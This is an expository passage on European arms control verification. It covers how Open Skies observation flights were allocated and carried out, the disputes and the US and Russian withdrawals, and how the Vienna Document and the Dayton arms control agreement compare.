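After the first distribution, the Open Skies Consultative Commission had to agree each year on the active quotas for the following year. The 75 per cent ceiling applied until the end of 2005. From 2006, a host had to accept its full passive quota if enough states asked.

The Delegation of Germany's *Quota distribution* (2010), a paper for a treaty review conference, describes how the parties divided the flights. A 2004 commission decision set the mechanism and timetable and assigned coordinators to sort out the requests for particular host states. From 2006, officials from the capitals and the national verification agencies met in Vienna for two days each autumn. They settled who would fly over whom and roughly scheduled the flights for the calendar year. The chair then drafted a decision, which the commission adopted by consensus, usually in October. Under the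 treaty, if the parties cannot agree within three weeks on a state's active quotas, that state keeps its quotas from the year before.

Shared flights did most to make agreement possible. When two or three states observe together, the flight uses one flight from each observer's active quota but only one from the host's passive quota, as the Arms Control Association explains. In 2005, 21 parties held a total of 40 rights to fly over Russia and Belarus, where the ceiling was 31. They made them fit through seven shared flights:

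- Germany shared one flight with France and another with Spain and Latvia.
- The United States shared one each with Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey.
- Canada shared one with Norway.
- France shared one with Portugal and Georgia.

These 16 rights took up only seven flights, which cut the total by nine, to exactly 31. According to the German paper, by 2010 sharing had allowed every state to receive the quotas it asked for. The NATO allies had no similarly easy solution in 1992, when an extra inspection for the United States meant one fewer for another state. But states that share a flight must agree on one route, because each flight has a single mission plan.

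The parties also had to keep flights from overlapping, because a host need not accept two at once. Under the procedure in *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, a copy of the treaty's annexes, states tell each other by 1 November how many flights they plan over each country in each quarter of the next year. No country may receive more than 16 flights in a quarter. If two states want the same dates and cannot agree, they draw lots.

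All of this takes very few staff. *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef 2020) estimates the commission's annual budget at between €700,000 and €1 million.

### One flight from notification to film

An observing state must notify the host at least 72 hours before its team arrives and tell all the other parties at the same time. The notice lists the people, the aircraft, the point of entry and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. The host replies within 24 hours.

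The host can require the observing state to use one of the host's aircraft, which is known as the taxi option. The Soviet Union demanded this right because it feared American technology on foreign planes. Otherwise, the observing state brings its own aircraft or borrows one from another party. Dunay thinks the negotiators gave the issue too much weight, since both sides inspect the aircraft and have people on board.

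In 2020 only nine states owned certified aircraft, and Bulgaria had stopped flying its own. The others leased a plane or joined another state's flight. A group of NATO members shared one pod of cameras and sensors, which they attached to their own Hercules transport planes, until most of them gave up the arrangement in 2013. The American OC-135B could cover more than 6,000 kilometres, while the Swedish and Romanian planes could cover less than 3,000, so most flights over Siberia from the airfield at Ulan-Ude used the American aircraft.

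The treaty permits cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar, provided that every party can buy the same equipment commercially. This condition was a compromise with the Soviet Union, which did not want the West to benefit from better technology. A camera's ground resolution, the smallest distance at which it can tell two objects apart, may be no finer than 30 centimetres. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, explains that the negotiators wanted observers to be able to identify military vehicles but not technical details such as a tank's antenna. The limits are 50 centimetres for infrared and three metres for radar, though by 2020 nobody was using either type of sensor.

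Before a state can use a type of aircraft, it must present one for certification, and every other party may send experts. They photograph a ground target painted with black and white bars to find the height at which each camera reaches 30-centimetre resolution. The plane may not use that camera below that height. The host's monitors can check this during the flight by reading the instruments, so the rule is one of the easier ones to enforce, like the two-metre door rule in CFE inspections.

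When a foreign plane lands, the host checks that its sensors are covered, because the plane may not take pictures on the way in. Up to ten of the host's inspectors can then search the aircraft, and the host can ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours. The visitors submit their route at least 24 hours before take-off. The host has four hours to respond and can propose changes because of bad weather, a closed airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it cannot put any place off limits. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the visitors can go home without the flight counting against their quota.

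The plane must fly straight between the points in its plan, without circling or crossing its own path. It must also stay at least ten kilometres away from the border of any state outside the treaty. The visit, from arrival to the end of the flight, can last no more than 96 hours unless the two states agree otherwise.

Spitzer points out that a day's warning of the route gives a host enough time to cover sensitive equipment. Open Skies is therefore better for observing airfields, barracks, ports and missile sites, which change slowly, than for finding troops on the move. A CFE host had only about nine hours to prepare a particular site, but it could close rooms and shroud equipment. An Open Skies host cannot hide anything too large to cover.

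When the visitors bring their own aircraft, the host may have two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one monitor for each sensor console. If the host supplies the aircraft, the visitors have the same number of people on board and may operate the sensors themselves.

The crew may not transmit any data during an observation flight. Afterwards, both sides watch as the film is sealed in containers. A laboratory in the host country must develop the film within three days, or one in the observing country within ten days, and up to two officials from the other side can follow every step. If there is only one negative, the observing state can keep it and the host gets a first-generation copy. Russia began flying with digital cameras in 2014. Crews save digital data on removable media and process it on equipment with no network connection.

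### Images that any party can obtain

Within seven days of leaving, the observing state sends every party a report on the flight, including its date, route and the periods when each sensor was running. Any party can then buy copies of the pictures from the observing state, which may not refuse. The copies must be made directly from the original data.

A small state gains more from access to other states' pictures than from its own flights. In 2005, Latvia had one flight over Sweden and a one-third share in a flight over Russia and Belarus, but it could request the pictures from every flight over Russia and Belarus that year, up to 31. A central inspectorate offers small members a similar benefit, because they see the results of far more inspections than they could carry out themselves.

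The evidence is also easier to trust than a report by another country's inspectors. A CFE inspection produced a count that absent governments had to trust, whereas Latvian analysts can count the tanks in an Open Skies photograph themselves. The observing and observed states process the film together, so neither could easily alter it without the other noticing.

Dunay thinks this arrangement is still useful despite satellites. Few parties have their own, and a country that relies on an ally's pictures can lose them if the alliance changes. Commercial operators have sometimes stopped supplying pictures of war zones when governments asked them to. Spitzer writes that the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Turkey and Ukraine valued Open Skies mainly for the images. Russia had its own satellites, but a 2001 analysis for its parliament found that the flights would provide detail of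 30 to 60 centimetres, which Russia essentially lacked.

Open Skies resembles an inspectorate only in making its pictures available to all the parties. Nobody analyses the pictures on the parties' behalf or rules on what they show, so a state without trained analysts may learn little from them. The state that makes the flight also chooses the route, so Latvia could buy pictures of a Russian base near its border only if some state had flown over it.

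### Who flew over whom

Russia made the first flight under the treaty in August 2002, and the United States made its first that December. The parties had completed 836 flights by the end of 2011 and more than 1,500 by 2019, which is about 90 a year. The quotas in the original list add up to 225, so states used fewer than half the flights the treaty allowed. The OSCE article reports that by 2012 some parties had stopped using their active quotas and only received other parties' flights.

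Almost a third of all flights up to 2020 went over Russia and Belarus. In 2017, according to Spitzer, the parties made about 100 flights. Russia and Belarus received 42, the maximum allowed, and the United States made 16 of those. Russia also made all 42 flights its group was allowed, covering nearly every NATO member and flying over the United States seven times. Russia or Belarus was therefore the observer or host on about 84 of the year's flights. Ukraine made another eight, over countries from Denmark to Turkey.

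NATO members did not use their quotas to fly over each other, because they had promised not to in an internal agreement that the United States initiated. When Hungary and Romania joined the alliance, they had to end a 1991 agreement that let each fly over the other. The flights over each other that they had received in the first distribution were gone by 2005. States outside the alliance still observed its members and one another. In 2005, Finland had flights over Germany and Sweden, and Sweden had one over Poland.

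The result looked much like the two-bloc system that the negotiators had rejected. One advantage for Russia was that NATO never used up its members' passive quotas with friendly flights, as the CFE rules had in theory allowed it to do. The Western states, in turn, could keep their aircraft and crews free for flights over Russia. After fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, they made about twenty flights over the Russian border region between April and July, nearly half of the year's quota.

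Allies also used each other's aircraft. According to Graef, European states and Canada made 57 flights on the American OC-135B between 2002 and 2019. In the same period, the United States took part in 89 shared flights over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, using European planes.

### Compared with the CFE quotas

| Rule | CFE Treaty (1990) | Open Skies Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive quota | A percentage of the military units and sites a state declares | A fixed number for each state or group |
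| Who divides the active quotas | Each of two groups, among its own members | All the parties, by consensus, every year |
| Membership of groups | Set by the treaty | Voluntary, with six months' notice |
| Observing allies | Up to five inspections a year in any one state | No special limit, but NATO members agreed not to |
| Who sees the results | The two states involved, which may choose to share them | Any party that pays for copies |

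A fixed number of flights is harder to manipulate than a quota based on a count of units. A government could lower its CFE quota by merging regiments or moving equipment out of the area, but it cannot shrink its territory. A fixed number is also easier to maintain through political change. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successors had to work out among themselves how to meet its CFE obligations, while Annex A of Open Skies gave Ukraine 12 flights and Russia and Belarus 42 together. The drawback is that a fixed quota ignores how much there is to see, so Germany must accept 12 flights a year whether it has 4,000 tanks or 400.

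The parties to Open Skies negotiated the distribution of flights together each year, so it could reflect what states wanted to know, and a newcomer such as Finland or Latvia could ask for flights without first joining a bloc. But because one decision covers everyone's flights, a single objection could block them all. A dispute between Georgia and Russia stopped all flights in 2018, despite the rule that keeps the previous year's quotas in place. Under the CFE treaty, by contrast, the Eastern states could still have inspected the West if the NATO allies had failed to agree on their quotas in 1992.

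## The disputes and withdrawals that weakened Open Skies

The dispute that stopped all Open Skies flights in 2018 was about how close aircraft could fly to Russia's border with Abkhazia. It began in May 2010, when Russia rejected the route of a joint American and Romanian flight over southern Russia because it came within ten kilometres of that border. Abkhazia and South Ossetia are regions of Georgia that broke away in the early 1990s, and Russia recognised both as independent states after its war with Georgia in August 2008. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border with a state outside the treaty, and Russia argued that this rule now applied to Abkhazia. The other parties still regarded Abkhazia as part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, so in their view aircraft could fly right up to the border.

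The treaty lets observers fly over a party's whole territory, but that right only works if the parties agree where each territory ends. The Open Skies Consultative Commission could not settle that question because Russia could block any decision there.

Georgia responded in April 2012 with a letter telling the commission's chair that it would no longer accept any flight in which Russia took part and would not fly over Russia. As Spitzer points out, the treaty does not let a party suspend its obligations towards only one other party. Until then the two countries had cooperated, even after the war. Russia flew over Georgia once a year from 2004 to 2011, sharing the flight with Britain. Georgia shared an American flight over Russia in late July 2008, about a week before the fighting began.

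In March 2018 Russia offered to reopen the strip if Georgia accepted Russian flights again. The two countries had still not reached an agreement by the end of 2020, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

### Kaliningrad and Crimea

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, separated from the rest of Russia. In April 2014 a Polish Open Skies flight followed a long zigzag route over it, and Russia complained that this had disrupted the region's airport. In June Russia limited Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres.

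Russia defended the limit by pointing out that it still accepted the same number of flights. The other parties replied that the treaty sets a maximum distance for each airfield and does not let a host add a shorter one for a particular region. The quota counted flights, so Russia could meet it while showing observers less of an area they especially wanted to see. An annex to the treaty provides for "special procedures" in territories more than 600 kilometres from the mainland, and Graef suggested that, as a compromise, the parties could have changed that threshold to cover Kaliningrad.

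In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Davis thinks Russia may have timed this to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

The United States had already retaliated, starting in January 2018, by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight accommodation at two air force bases that Russian crews used. Washington described these steps as a way to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia instead kept the Kaliningrad limit and reduced the number of airfields open to American observation aircraft, which left both sides with less access than before.

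In 2019 Russia refused a joint Canadian and American flight over a military exercise, citing flight safety. Other governments cannot easily check whether a safety concern is genuine. Russia said it had offered another slot, which the United States turned down. It also accused Britain and France of closing their overseas territories to flights, and Britain, Norway and Canada of setting minimum altitudes that prevented Russian cameras from reaching the full permitted resolution.

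After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia invited the other parties to fly over it as part of their flights over Russia. They declined because accepting would have meant treating Crimea as Russian territory. They still recognised it as Ukrainian, but Ukraine did not control the airspace. Flights over the rest of Russia and Ukraine continued that year, but the parties could no longer get images of Crimea under the treaty.

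### The year without flights

When the parties met in October 2017 to divide up the 2018 flights, Russia asked for one over Georgia, as it had in several previous years. The earlier requests had failed or Russia had withdrawn them, but this time neither country gave way. Georgia could not reject that flight alone, so it refused to approve the whole distribution. The United States, Britain and Canada supported Georgia's position on Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

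The parties made no quota flights in 2018 because of a dispute over one requested flight. Their crews kept in practice with training flights, many arranged between two countries.

It is unclear why the rule that carries over the previous year's quotas did not keep the flights going. One possible reason is that the 2017 distribution gave Russia no flight over Georgia, so reusing it would have settled the dispute in Georgia's favour.

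Georgia still got its way. Russia dropped its request, and on 22 October 2018 the commission agreed on the quotas for 2019. Russia had more to lose from the stoppage, since it normally made 42 flights a year and Georgia made few. Georgia lost access to new pictures of Russia, but it had already given up its own flights there in 2012. A consensus rule gives the most leverage to a state that can easily do without what it is blocking.

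The same problem could return every autumn. Georgia has to accept four flights a year, and Graef warned in 2020 that Russia might get one of them if the United States stopped asking for flights there. Requests from friendly states had therefore helped keep Russia out. NATO had feared the same tactic under the CFE Treaty.

The consensus rule had already kept the commission from taking any decisions between January 2011 and July 2012, because Greece and Turkey disagreed about its agenda. Greece wanted every agenda to mention Cyprus's application to join the treaty, which Turkey had vetoed in 2002, and Turkey objected. Flights seem to have continued during that deadlock, since Graef describes the 2018 stoppage as the only one of its kind.

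### The American withdrawal

The United States announced on 21 May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and it left on 22 November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russian violations and said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. "Until they adhere we will pull out," President Trump said, according to Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies*.

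The US government's own compliance reports weaken this case. The published versions from 2005 to 2017 raised serious concerns about Russia but did not find it "in violation" of the treaty. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration drafted in full, did find a violation. But Russia had closed the strip near Abkhazia in 2010 and limited the Kaliningrad flights in 2014. Most of the conduct the report cited was therefore several years old, and the main change was in how the US government judged it.

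Most allies agreed with Washington about Russia's conduct but disagreed with its decision to leave the treaty. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, blamed Russian flight restrictions for undermining the treaty. The foreign ministers of ten NATO members, together with those of Finland and Sweden, said they shared the concerns about Russia, regretted the American decision and would keep applying the treaty. Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that withdrawal would not solve problems with another party's compliance.

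Earlier in May, a group of 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, had warned that Russia could go on photographing American forces in Europe while the United States would lose its flights over Russia. Graef and his colleague Moritz Kütt, whom The Moscow Times (2021) quotes, thought the exit would be an important loss for European allies, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites.

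The withdrawal was also legally disputed in the United States. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice to the other parties, and the administration had not done so. In an analysis published in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon, 2020), the Georgetown law professor David Koplow called the decision misguided, but noted that the US Constitution sets no procedure for leaving a treaty and that presidents have sometimes done so alone. Rejoining would have been much harder, since it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

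### Had satellites replaced the flights?

Critics also argued that the flights had become obsolete. Commercial satellites could provide images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, finer than the treaty's limit of 30, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Military satellites provide even finer images. Satellites also need no permission, so disputes over territorial status don't stop them from photographing Crimea, Kaliningrad and the Abkhazian border, where the treaty worked worst.

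Aircraft kept some technical advantages over satellites. They can fly below cloud and choose a route, whereas a satellite follows a fixed orbit. They can also carry better heat sensors. The treaty allows infrared images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, while Spitzer put the resolution of commercial thermal satellites in 2018 at several tens of metres. But no party was using infrared sensors by then, so this advantage was more potential than real. Germany's new observation plane, an Airbus A319, was the first to carry an infrared sensor when its certification flights began in 2021, Fiorenza (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes.

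The stronger reply is that other governments have more reason to trust Open Skies pictures. Officers from the observed country take part in the whole process, so their government can hardly call a picture fake if it shows tanks where there should be none. It could easily say that about a picture supplied by a rival's intelligence agency or bought from an American company. Spitzer thinks satellite imagery cannot match this protection against falsification.

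This advantage matters most when a state has to persuade many other governments that something happened. It did little to hold the treaty together, because the disputes over Georgia, Kaliningrad and Crimea were about where aircraft could fly, not whether the images were genuine.

Russia and the United States were both still spending money on Open Skies flights in 2018, which suggests that their armed forces did not consider the flights obsolete. That August, Congress approved $222 million for two new aircraft to replace American planes from the 1960s that had broken down on several missions. Russia certified two new aircraft in September. The US Air Force cancelled its purchase in July 2020, after the United States announced that it would leave the treaty.

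The flights added little information for Washington, which has the best satellites in the world, but more for its allies.

### Russia's demands

On 12 November 2020, ten days before the American exit took effect, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, set two conditions for Russia to stay in the treaty. The other parties had to confirm in writing that they would allow flights over all their territory, including places with American bases. They also had to commit not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States.

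The first condition only restated an existing duty. The second was harder to satisfy because any party can buy copies of the pictures from any flight. The United States lost this right when it withdrew, but 26 of the remaining 33 parties were its NATO allies, and each could obtain every picture of Russia. If even one ally had passed on copies, Washington would have had the benefits of the treaty without opening its own territory. Russia therefore needed a promise from every party, including those that never flew, not just from the few that flew over it most.

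No one could have checked whether states kept the promise not to share the pictures, because a party with a digital copy can make another without leaving a trace. Graef doubted that Russia was mainly worried about the leak itself, since American satellites could already take pictures at least as good as those from the flights. He thought Russia cared more about its status relative to the United States. He had advised the Europeans and Canada to confirm publicly that they would not share the pictures, even though no one could verify it.

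Russia put a draft decision on data security to the commission on 11 December 2020, for discussion at a meeting in late January. On 17 December President Putin said that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and hand everything to the Americans. On 22 December, before that meeting, the foreign ministry told the other parties in a note that Russia would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the commission. Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it would start the process of leaving.

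Joe Biden, who became president that month, had criticised the American withdrawal as a candidate, and Russian officials said they might reconsider if the United States returned. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the State Department told allies at the end of March that rejoining while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the "wrong message", and told Moscow in late May that the United States would not return. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

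### What the remaining parties do

The parties redistributed the quotas after the first withdrawal. In October 2020 they agreed on the flights for 2021, and Russia moved the flights it would have made over the United States to Europe. This involved only about six flights a year, and Russia had not reached its limit over most European countries. Losing the American contribution to the commission's budget also mattered little. The United States had paid about 12.6 per cent of that budget, and Graef calculated that even the largest remaining contributors would each have to add less than €17,000 a year.

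By then Russia had stopped making its own observation flights and had introduced quarantine rules that made it almost impossible for foreign teams to visit on time.

The second withdrawal, Russia's, removed the main reason for flying. Canada, for example, had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus. In October 2021 some states still asked for flights over Russia in 2022. Russia refused, and at the end of the year the parties had not agreed on the 2022 quotas.

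Russia had also dissolved its group with Belarus in June 2021, which left Belarus in the treaty without an aircraft or sensors. The treaty's airfields and entry points for the group were all in Russia, so visiting crews had no agreed way to fly over Belarus. Belarus neither planned nor accepted any flights for 2022.

The original list of passive quotas shows how little remained to observe. Without the United States, Russia and Belarus, it contains 141 flights a year. Of these, 129 are over countries that now belong to NATO, whose members do not fly over each other. The other 12 are over Ukraine, where unarmed observation planes cannot safely fly during the war. Georgia, with its four flights, and Bosnia and Herzegovina are the main places NATO members can still visit.

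Aircraft were already scarce when Sweden decided to stop leasing its plane to other countries from 2022. Germany's A319 has since filled part of the gap.

The treaty remains in force. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, the commission meets monthly, but a German government report to parliament lists meetings only in April, July and October 2025. The parties also held their fifth review conference in Vienna that October. Germany took part in 12 multinational observation and training flights that year and lent its A319 to allies and partners. Figures for how the parties have divided their quotas since 2022 are hard to find. Much of the remaining activity seems meant to keep crews trained and the rules usable in case Russia or the United States returns.

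In November 2026, European diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss reviving Open Skies with Russia, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Ready to Discuss Security Issues With European Countries on Bilateral Basis* (2026) reported that Yulia Zhdanova, who leads Russia's delegation to arms control talks in Vienna, offered in early December to discuss security with individual European countries.

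Bilateral talks alone could not bring Russia back into the treaty. Russia would have to apply like any new member and renegotiate its quota, airfields and flight distances. It had refused to let the United States rejoin by a shorter route. The commission decides on applications by consensus, so Ukraine or Georgia could block Russia, as Turkey has blocked Cyprus.

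## The Vienna Document and the Dayton arms control agreement compared

Two other European agreements from the 1990s also had states inspect one another, but they did not divide inspections between blocs or allocate them in yearly negotiations. Under the Vienna Document, any member can ask to inspect any other, and the host accepts requests until its quota runs out. Under the arms control agreement that followed the Dayton peace accords, a few former enemies inspected one another, and an outside organisation helped run the process.

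### Passive quotas without active quotas

The Vienna Document grew out of earlier promises to announce large military exercises, so that no state could disguise an attack as a manoeuvre. The members of the CSCE, now the OSCE, adopted it in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. It applies to all 57 OSCE states and does not limit weapons. It is a political commitment, so changes to it need no ratification. Members exchange data on their forces every year, announce exercises above a certain size, and let one another check this information.

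Inspections are one of two ways of checking under the Vienna Document. An inspection covers an area of land where the inspecting state thinks a large exercise may be under way, but the team cannot enter barracks or other military installations there. A state has to accept three inspections a year, and no more than one from the same state. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006), a team can include people from up to three states, so at most nine of the other 56 members can help inspect a country in any year.

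During an evaluation visit, the visitors spend up to 12 hours at a particular unit or headquarters, comparing what they see with the yearly data. A state accepts one visit for every 60 units it reports, up to 15. It can decline a visit up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in all.

These quotas are very small. Richter (2021), in *A Framework for Arms Control*, a study for the Austrian defence ministry, calculates that Russia had to accept three evaluation visits in 2021, France two and every other state one. Including its three inspections, Russia had to accept six visits a year, whereas it had accepted almost 50 inspections a year under the CFE Treaty until 2007. One evaluation visit for every 60 units is a rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of objects under the CFE Treaty.

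The Vienna Document has passive quotas but no active ones, so a state may ask to inspect as many countries as it likes. No group or committee decides who goes where. The host must accept valid requests until its quota runs out, and then it tells the other members. The American guidance lists standard notices for the "exhaustion" of each quota. In practice, inspections are first come, first served, and the quotas reset every January.

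### Quotas that ran out in the spring

In 2014 Russia's inspection quota ran out in less than three months. Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014) reported that on 19 March, the day after Russia annexed Crimea, a Russian official said an upcoming Ukrainian inspection would be the last in the country that year. For the remaining nine months, during which war began in eastern Ukraine, Russia could refuse any further request to inspect its exercises.

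Governments had foreseen this problem. At a review meeting in March 2009, the Netherlands complained that members were using up the quotas on minor military activities and had none left when something significant happened. It proposed a "gentlemen's agreement" not to misuse inspections, according to a leaked American cable, US Mission to the OSCE's *AIAM March 3-4* (2009). But a state that held back would gain nothing unless all the others did too, because any of them could use the slot it left. Belgium insisted at the meeting that each state had the right to decide when to inspect.

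Inspections were scarce only in certain countries. In 2008 the OSCE had 56 members, 54 of them with territory in the area the Vienna Document covers. Each of the 54 had to accept three inspections a year, so the quotas allowed 162. Members carried out 109, leaving about a third unused, even though governments were competing for places in countries such as Russia. They could not transfer a spare inspection from Luxembourg to Russia. The CFE system did not allow such transfers either, but its busiest host also had the largest quota, while the Vienna Document sets the same quota for Russia and Luxembourg.

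The shortage of evaluation visits added to the problem. Denmark told the 2009 meeting that some inspections were replacing evaluation visits, which suggests that governments that could not visit a barracks were asking to inspect an area of countryside instead. Norway and Denmark therefore wanted more evaluation visits, partly to free up inspections for their proper purpose.

### Coordination among friends

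The Vienna Document has no allocation rule, so NATO made its own. Its Verification Coordinating Committee, which shared out the CFE inspections, also coordinated the allies' requests under the Vienna Document. A leaked cable, US Mission to NATO's *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007), describes one round in December 2007. The United States took the lead in inspections of Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kazakhstan and Russia. It also agreed to lead an evaluation visit to Croatia with a Bulgarian guest, while Bulgaria led one to Bosnia with an American guest.

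None of these countries belonged to NATO at the time. By agreeing who would go where, the allies avoided wasting requests on a country whose quota another ally was about to use up. But they could not reserve places. A state outside the alliance could still submit its request first, and the committee had no authority over Sweden or Switzerland.

Some allies wanted to bring non-member states into the planning. The previous record of the committee's decisions mentioned an agreement to discuss coordination with non-members in Vienna, but the United States said it had not agreed to this, and the chair postponed the matter. The Nordic and Baltic states already met on their own. Norway told the committee that Sweden and Finland planned no Vienna Document visits before 15 March, which was useful because the quotas can run out by then.

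Russia and Belarus coordinated in a less helpful way. *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025), a European Leadership Network review of OSCE security agreements, reports that the two countries often used up their quotas early in the year and invited each other to visit, which left little room for anyone else. The report gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how many places other states lost.

The rules made it easy for friendly states to use up Russia's inspection quota. Belarus could take only one of the three inspections Russia had to accept each year, but two more friendly states could have taken the rest. The Soviet Union's CFE quota had been too large for its allies to use up in this way.

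### The war in Ukraine

In 2014, Ukraine got around the quotas by inviting more inspectors than it had to accept. By October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits there, according to the online encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Most of these visits must have been voluntary, since Ukraine's obligatory quota was three inspections and a few evaluation visits. Richter points out that voluntary inspections also let Ukraine exclude Russian inspectors, whom it might have had to accept under the ordinary rules.

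Over the same period, 11 states carried out five visits in Russia, all of which Russia's ordinary quotas could have covered. Extra visits need the host's consent, so they are easy to arrange in a country that wants witnesses, but any other country can refuse them.

Ukraine's government could not guarantee access to areas it did not control. In the spring of 2014, Russian-backed separatists in the east took a German-led team of eight military visitors hostage, and the OSCE helped negotiate their release. The separatists had never signed the Vienna Document and had no interest in revealing their forces. A British team had earlier faced a milder version of this problem in Moldova, where border guards from the breakaway region of Transnistria turned it back.

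Some governments have refused visits under the Vienna Document. The document excuses a host in cases of force majeure, meaning events beyond its control, but does not say which events qualify. Tajikistan used this clause in 2007 to turn away Swiss and Italian inspectors, blaming bad weather and an energy crisis. Georgia used it after the 2008 war to refuse a Russian request, arguing that Russia's invasion and occupation were clearly outside its control. Uzbekistan refused a German and Swiss team in 2008 and gave no reason.

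Vienna Document members have also disagreed about the size of military exercises. They must invite observers to any exercise of 13,000 troops or more. Before the Zapad exercise of September 2017, Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part, and Russia said that its own part fell below the threshold. Dunay (2017), in *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE*, thinks Russia deliberately kept its figures under the limit. NATO officials estimated that about 70,000 troops took part, and Ukraine estimated more than 240,000.

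Richter considers these estimates greatly exaggerated and blames much of the confusion on the counting rules, which leave out naval forces, air defence and several other kinds of troops. Sweden, for example, announced 12,500 troops for its exercise that same month, but 21,500 took part if every unit is counted. More inspections would help settle such arguments only if the members first agreed on what to count.

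### Attempts to enlarge the quotas

In 2009 Norway proposed doubling the number of evaluation visits on a voluntary basis, which would have raised the rate from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent of units. Denmark wanted to add one person to each team, making five for an inspection and four for an evaluation visit, so that more states could join. Canada, the Czech Republic and Greece supported both ideas, though Greece, along with Kazakhstan and Slovakia, worried about the cost during the financial crisis. Norway and Denmark replied that their plan would save money, because evaluation visits cost less than inspections and would replace some of them.

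The argument was partly about what the visits were for. Sweden valued the contacts because the 109 inspections in 2008 had brought together more than 1,000 arms control staff. Italy answered that maintaining good relations was not the purpose of an inspection. The 2011 edition left the quotas unchanged.

After 2014 the Western states pressed harder, and Russia stopped cooperating. It withdrew its own earlier proposals when NATO returned to a policy of deterrence. Russia thought the Western proposals were meant only to expose its forces and to avoid new talks on limiting weapons. Van Ham (2018), in *Modernizing conventional arms control in the Euro-Atlantic region*, notes that NATO's secretary general called for new negotiations in 2015. Watson describes ideas for additional inspections in a crisis, and for fact-finding missions, run by a neutral OSCE body, that would not count against any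 quota.

In 2019 Germany and 33 other states, including every NATO member, submitted a package of reforms to the Vienna Document. Russia rejected it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), and this blocked the package because the members decide by consensus. Neighbours can still agree on extra measures between themselves, as Hungary has with Ukraine and several others. But these agreements also depend on good relations, and Russia ended its agreement with Lithuania in 2014.

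Russia kept accepting some visits until shortly before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2021 Sweden and Estonia sent inspectors to the area around Voronezh, where Russian forces had not withdrawn as expected, but they found no stores, equipment or vehicles. In January 2022 Russia suspended its participation, citing the pandemic, and since March 2022 it has not taken part at all.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, credits the Vienna Document with helping states draw attention to Russia's military build-up before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and considers early warning the most such agreements can offer against a government set on war. The warning seems to have come less from inspections than from the right to demand an explanation of unusual military activity. That right has no yearly quota, and Ukraine used it in 2021 and 2022.

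Most other members still follow the Vienna Document. In 2023, 52 of the 57 members sent their yearly data on time, and Germany reported in December 2025 that many visits were still taking place outside Russia. Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only partly.

### The Dayton agreement

The Dayton accords ended the war in Bosnia at the end of 1995. Article IV of their military annex required the former enemies to negotiate limits on their heavy weapons under the OSCE's guidance, and they signed the resulting agreement in Florence in June 1996. The parties were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The two halves of Bosnia, the Federation and Republika Srpska, each had an army and also signed. The agreement has had four member states since Montenegro became independent in 2006.

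The accords kept the parties from stalling over the numbers by setting a formula that would apply if the talks failed. Yugoslavia could keep 75 per cent of its existing weapons in each category, and Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30 per cent of Yugoslavia's existing total. This 5:2:2 ratio roughly matched their populations. The formula split Bosnia's share two to one between the Federation and Republika Srpska. The agreement used the same ratio for the CFE Treaty's five kinds of weapons. Yugoslavia could have 1,025 tanks, and Croatia and Bosnia 410 each. Bosnia's 410 were divided into 273 for the Federation and 137 for Republika Srpska.

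The parties inspected one another, as in the CFE Treaty, but with help from the OSCE and its other member states. The OSCE appointed a representative to oversee the work, and other member states lent inspectors to the teams. According to the European Leadership Network, the OSCE also organised the inspections, trained local officers and helped to monitor compliance. In December 2014, after 18 years, the parties took full responsibility for this work. The OSCE still helps to arrange their meetings.

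Most of the CFE's Eastern states had no such support in 1992. In the Balkans, the lent inspectors came from states outside the agreement, which probably made it easier for armies that had been fighting months earlier to accept the teams and their findings.

The parties to the Dayton agreement have cut their tanks, artillery and aircraft substantially, and the European Leadership Network reports that their holdings have stayed below the limits and that they still exchange information. This is a good record, but compliance has been fairly easy. The parties have not fought one another since 1995, foreign peacekeepers were in Bosnia from the start, and a state that wants fewer tanks than it is allowed has no reason to cheat.

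Allocation was also easier with so few members. Four states form only six pairs, while the 57 states of the Vienna Document form 1,596. An outside organiser could therefore support the Dayton parties with a small staff, which would be much harder for an agreement as large as the Vienna Document.

The table compares the two agreements with the CFE and Open Skies treaties.

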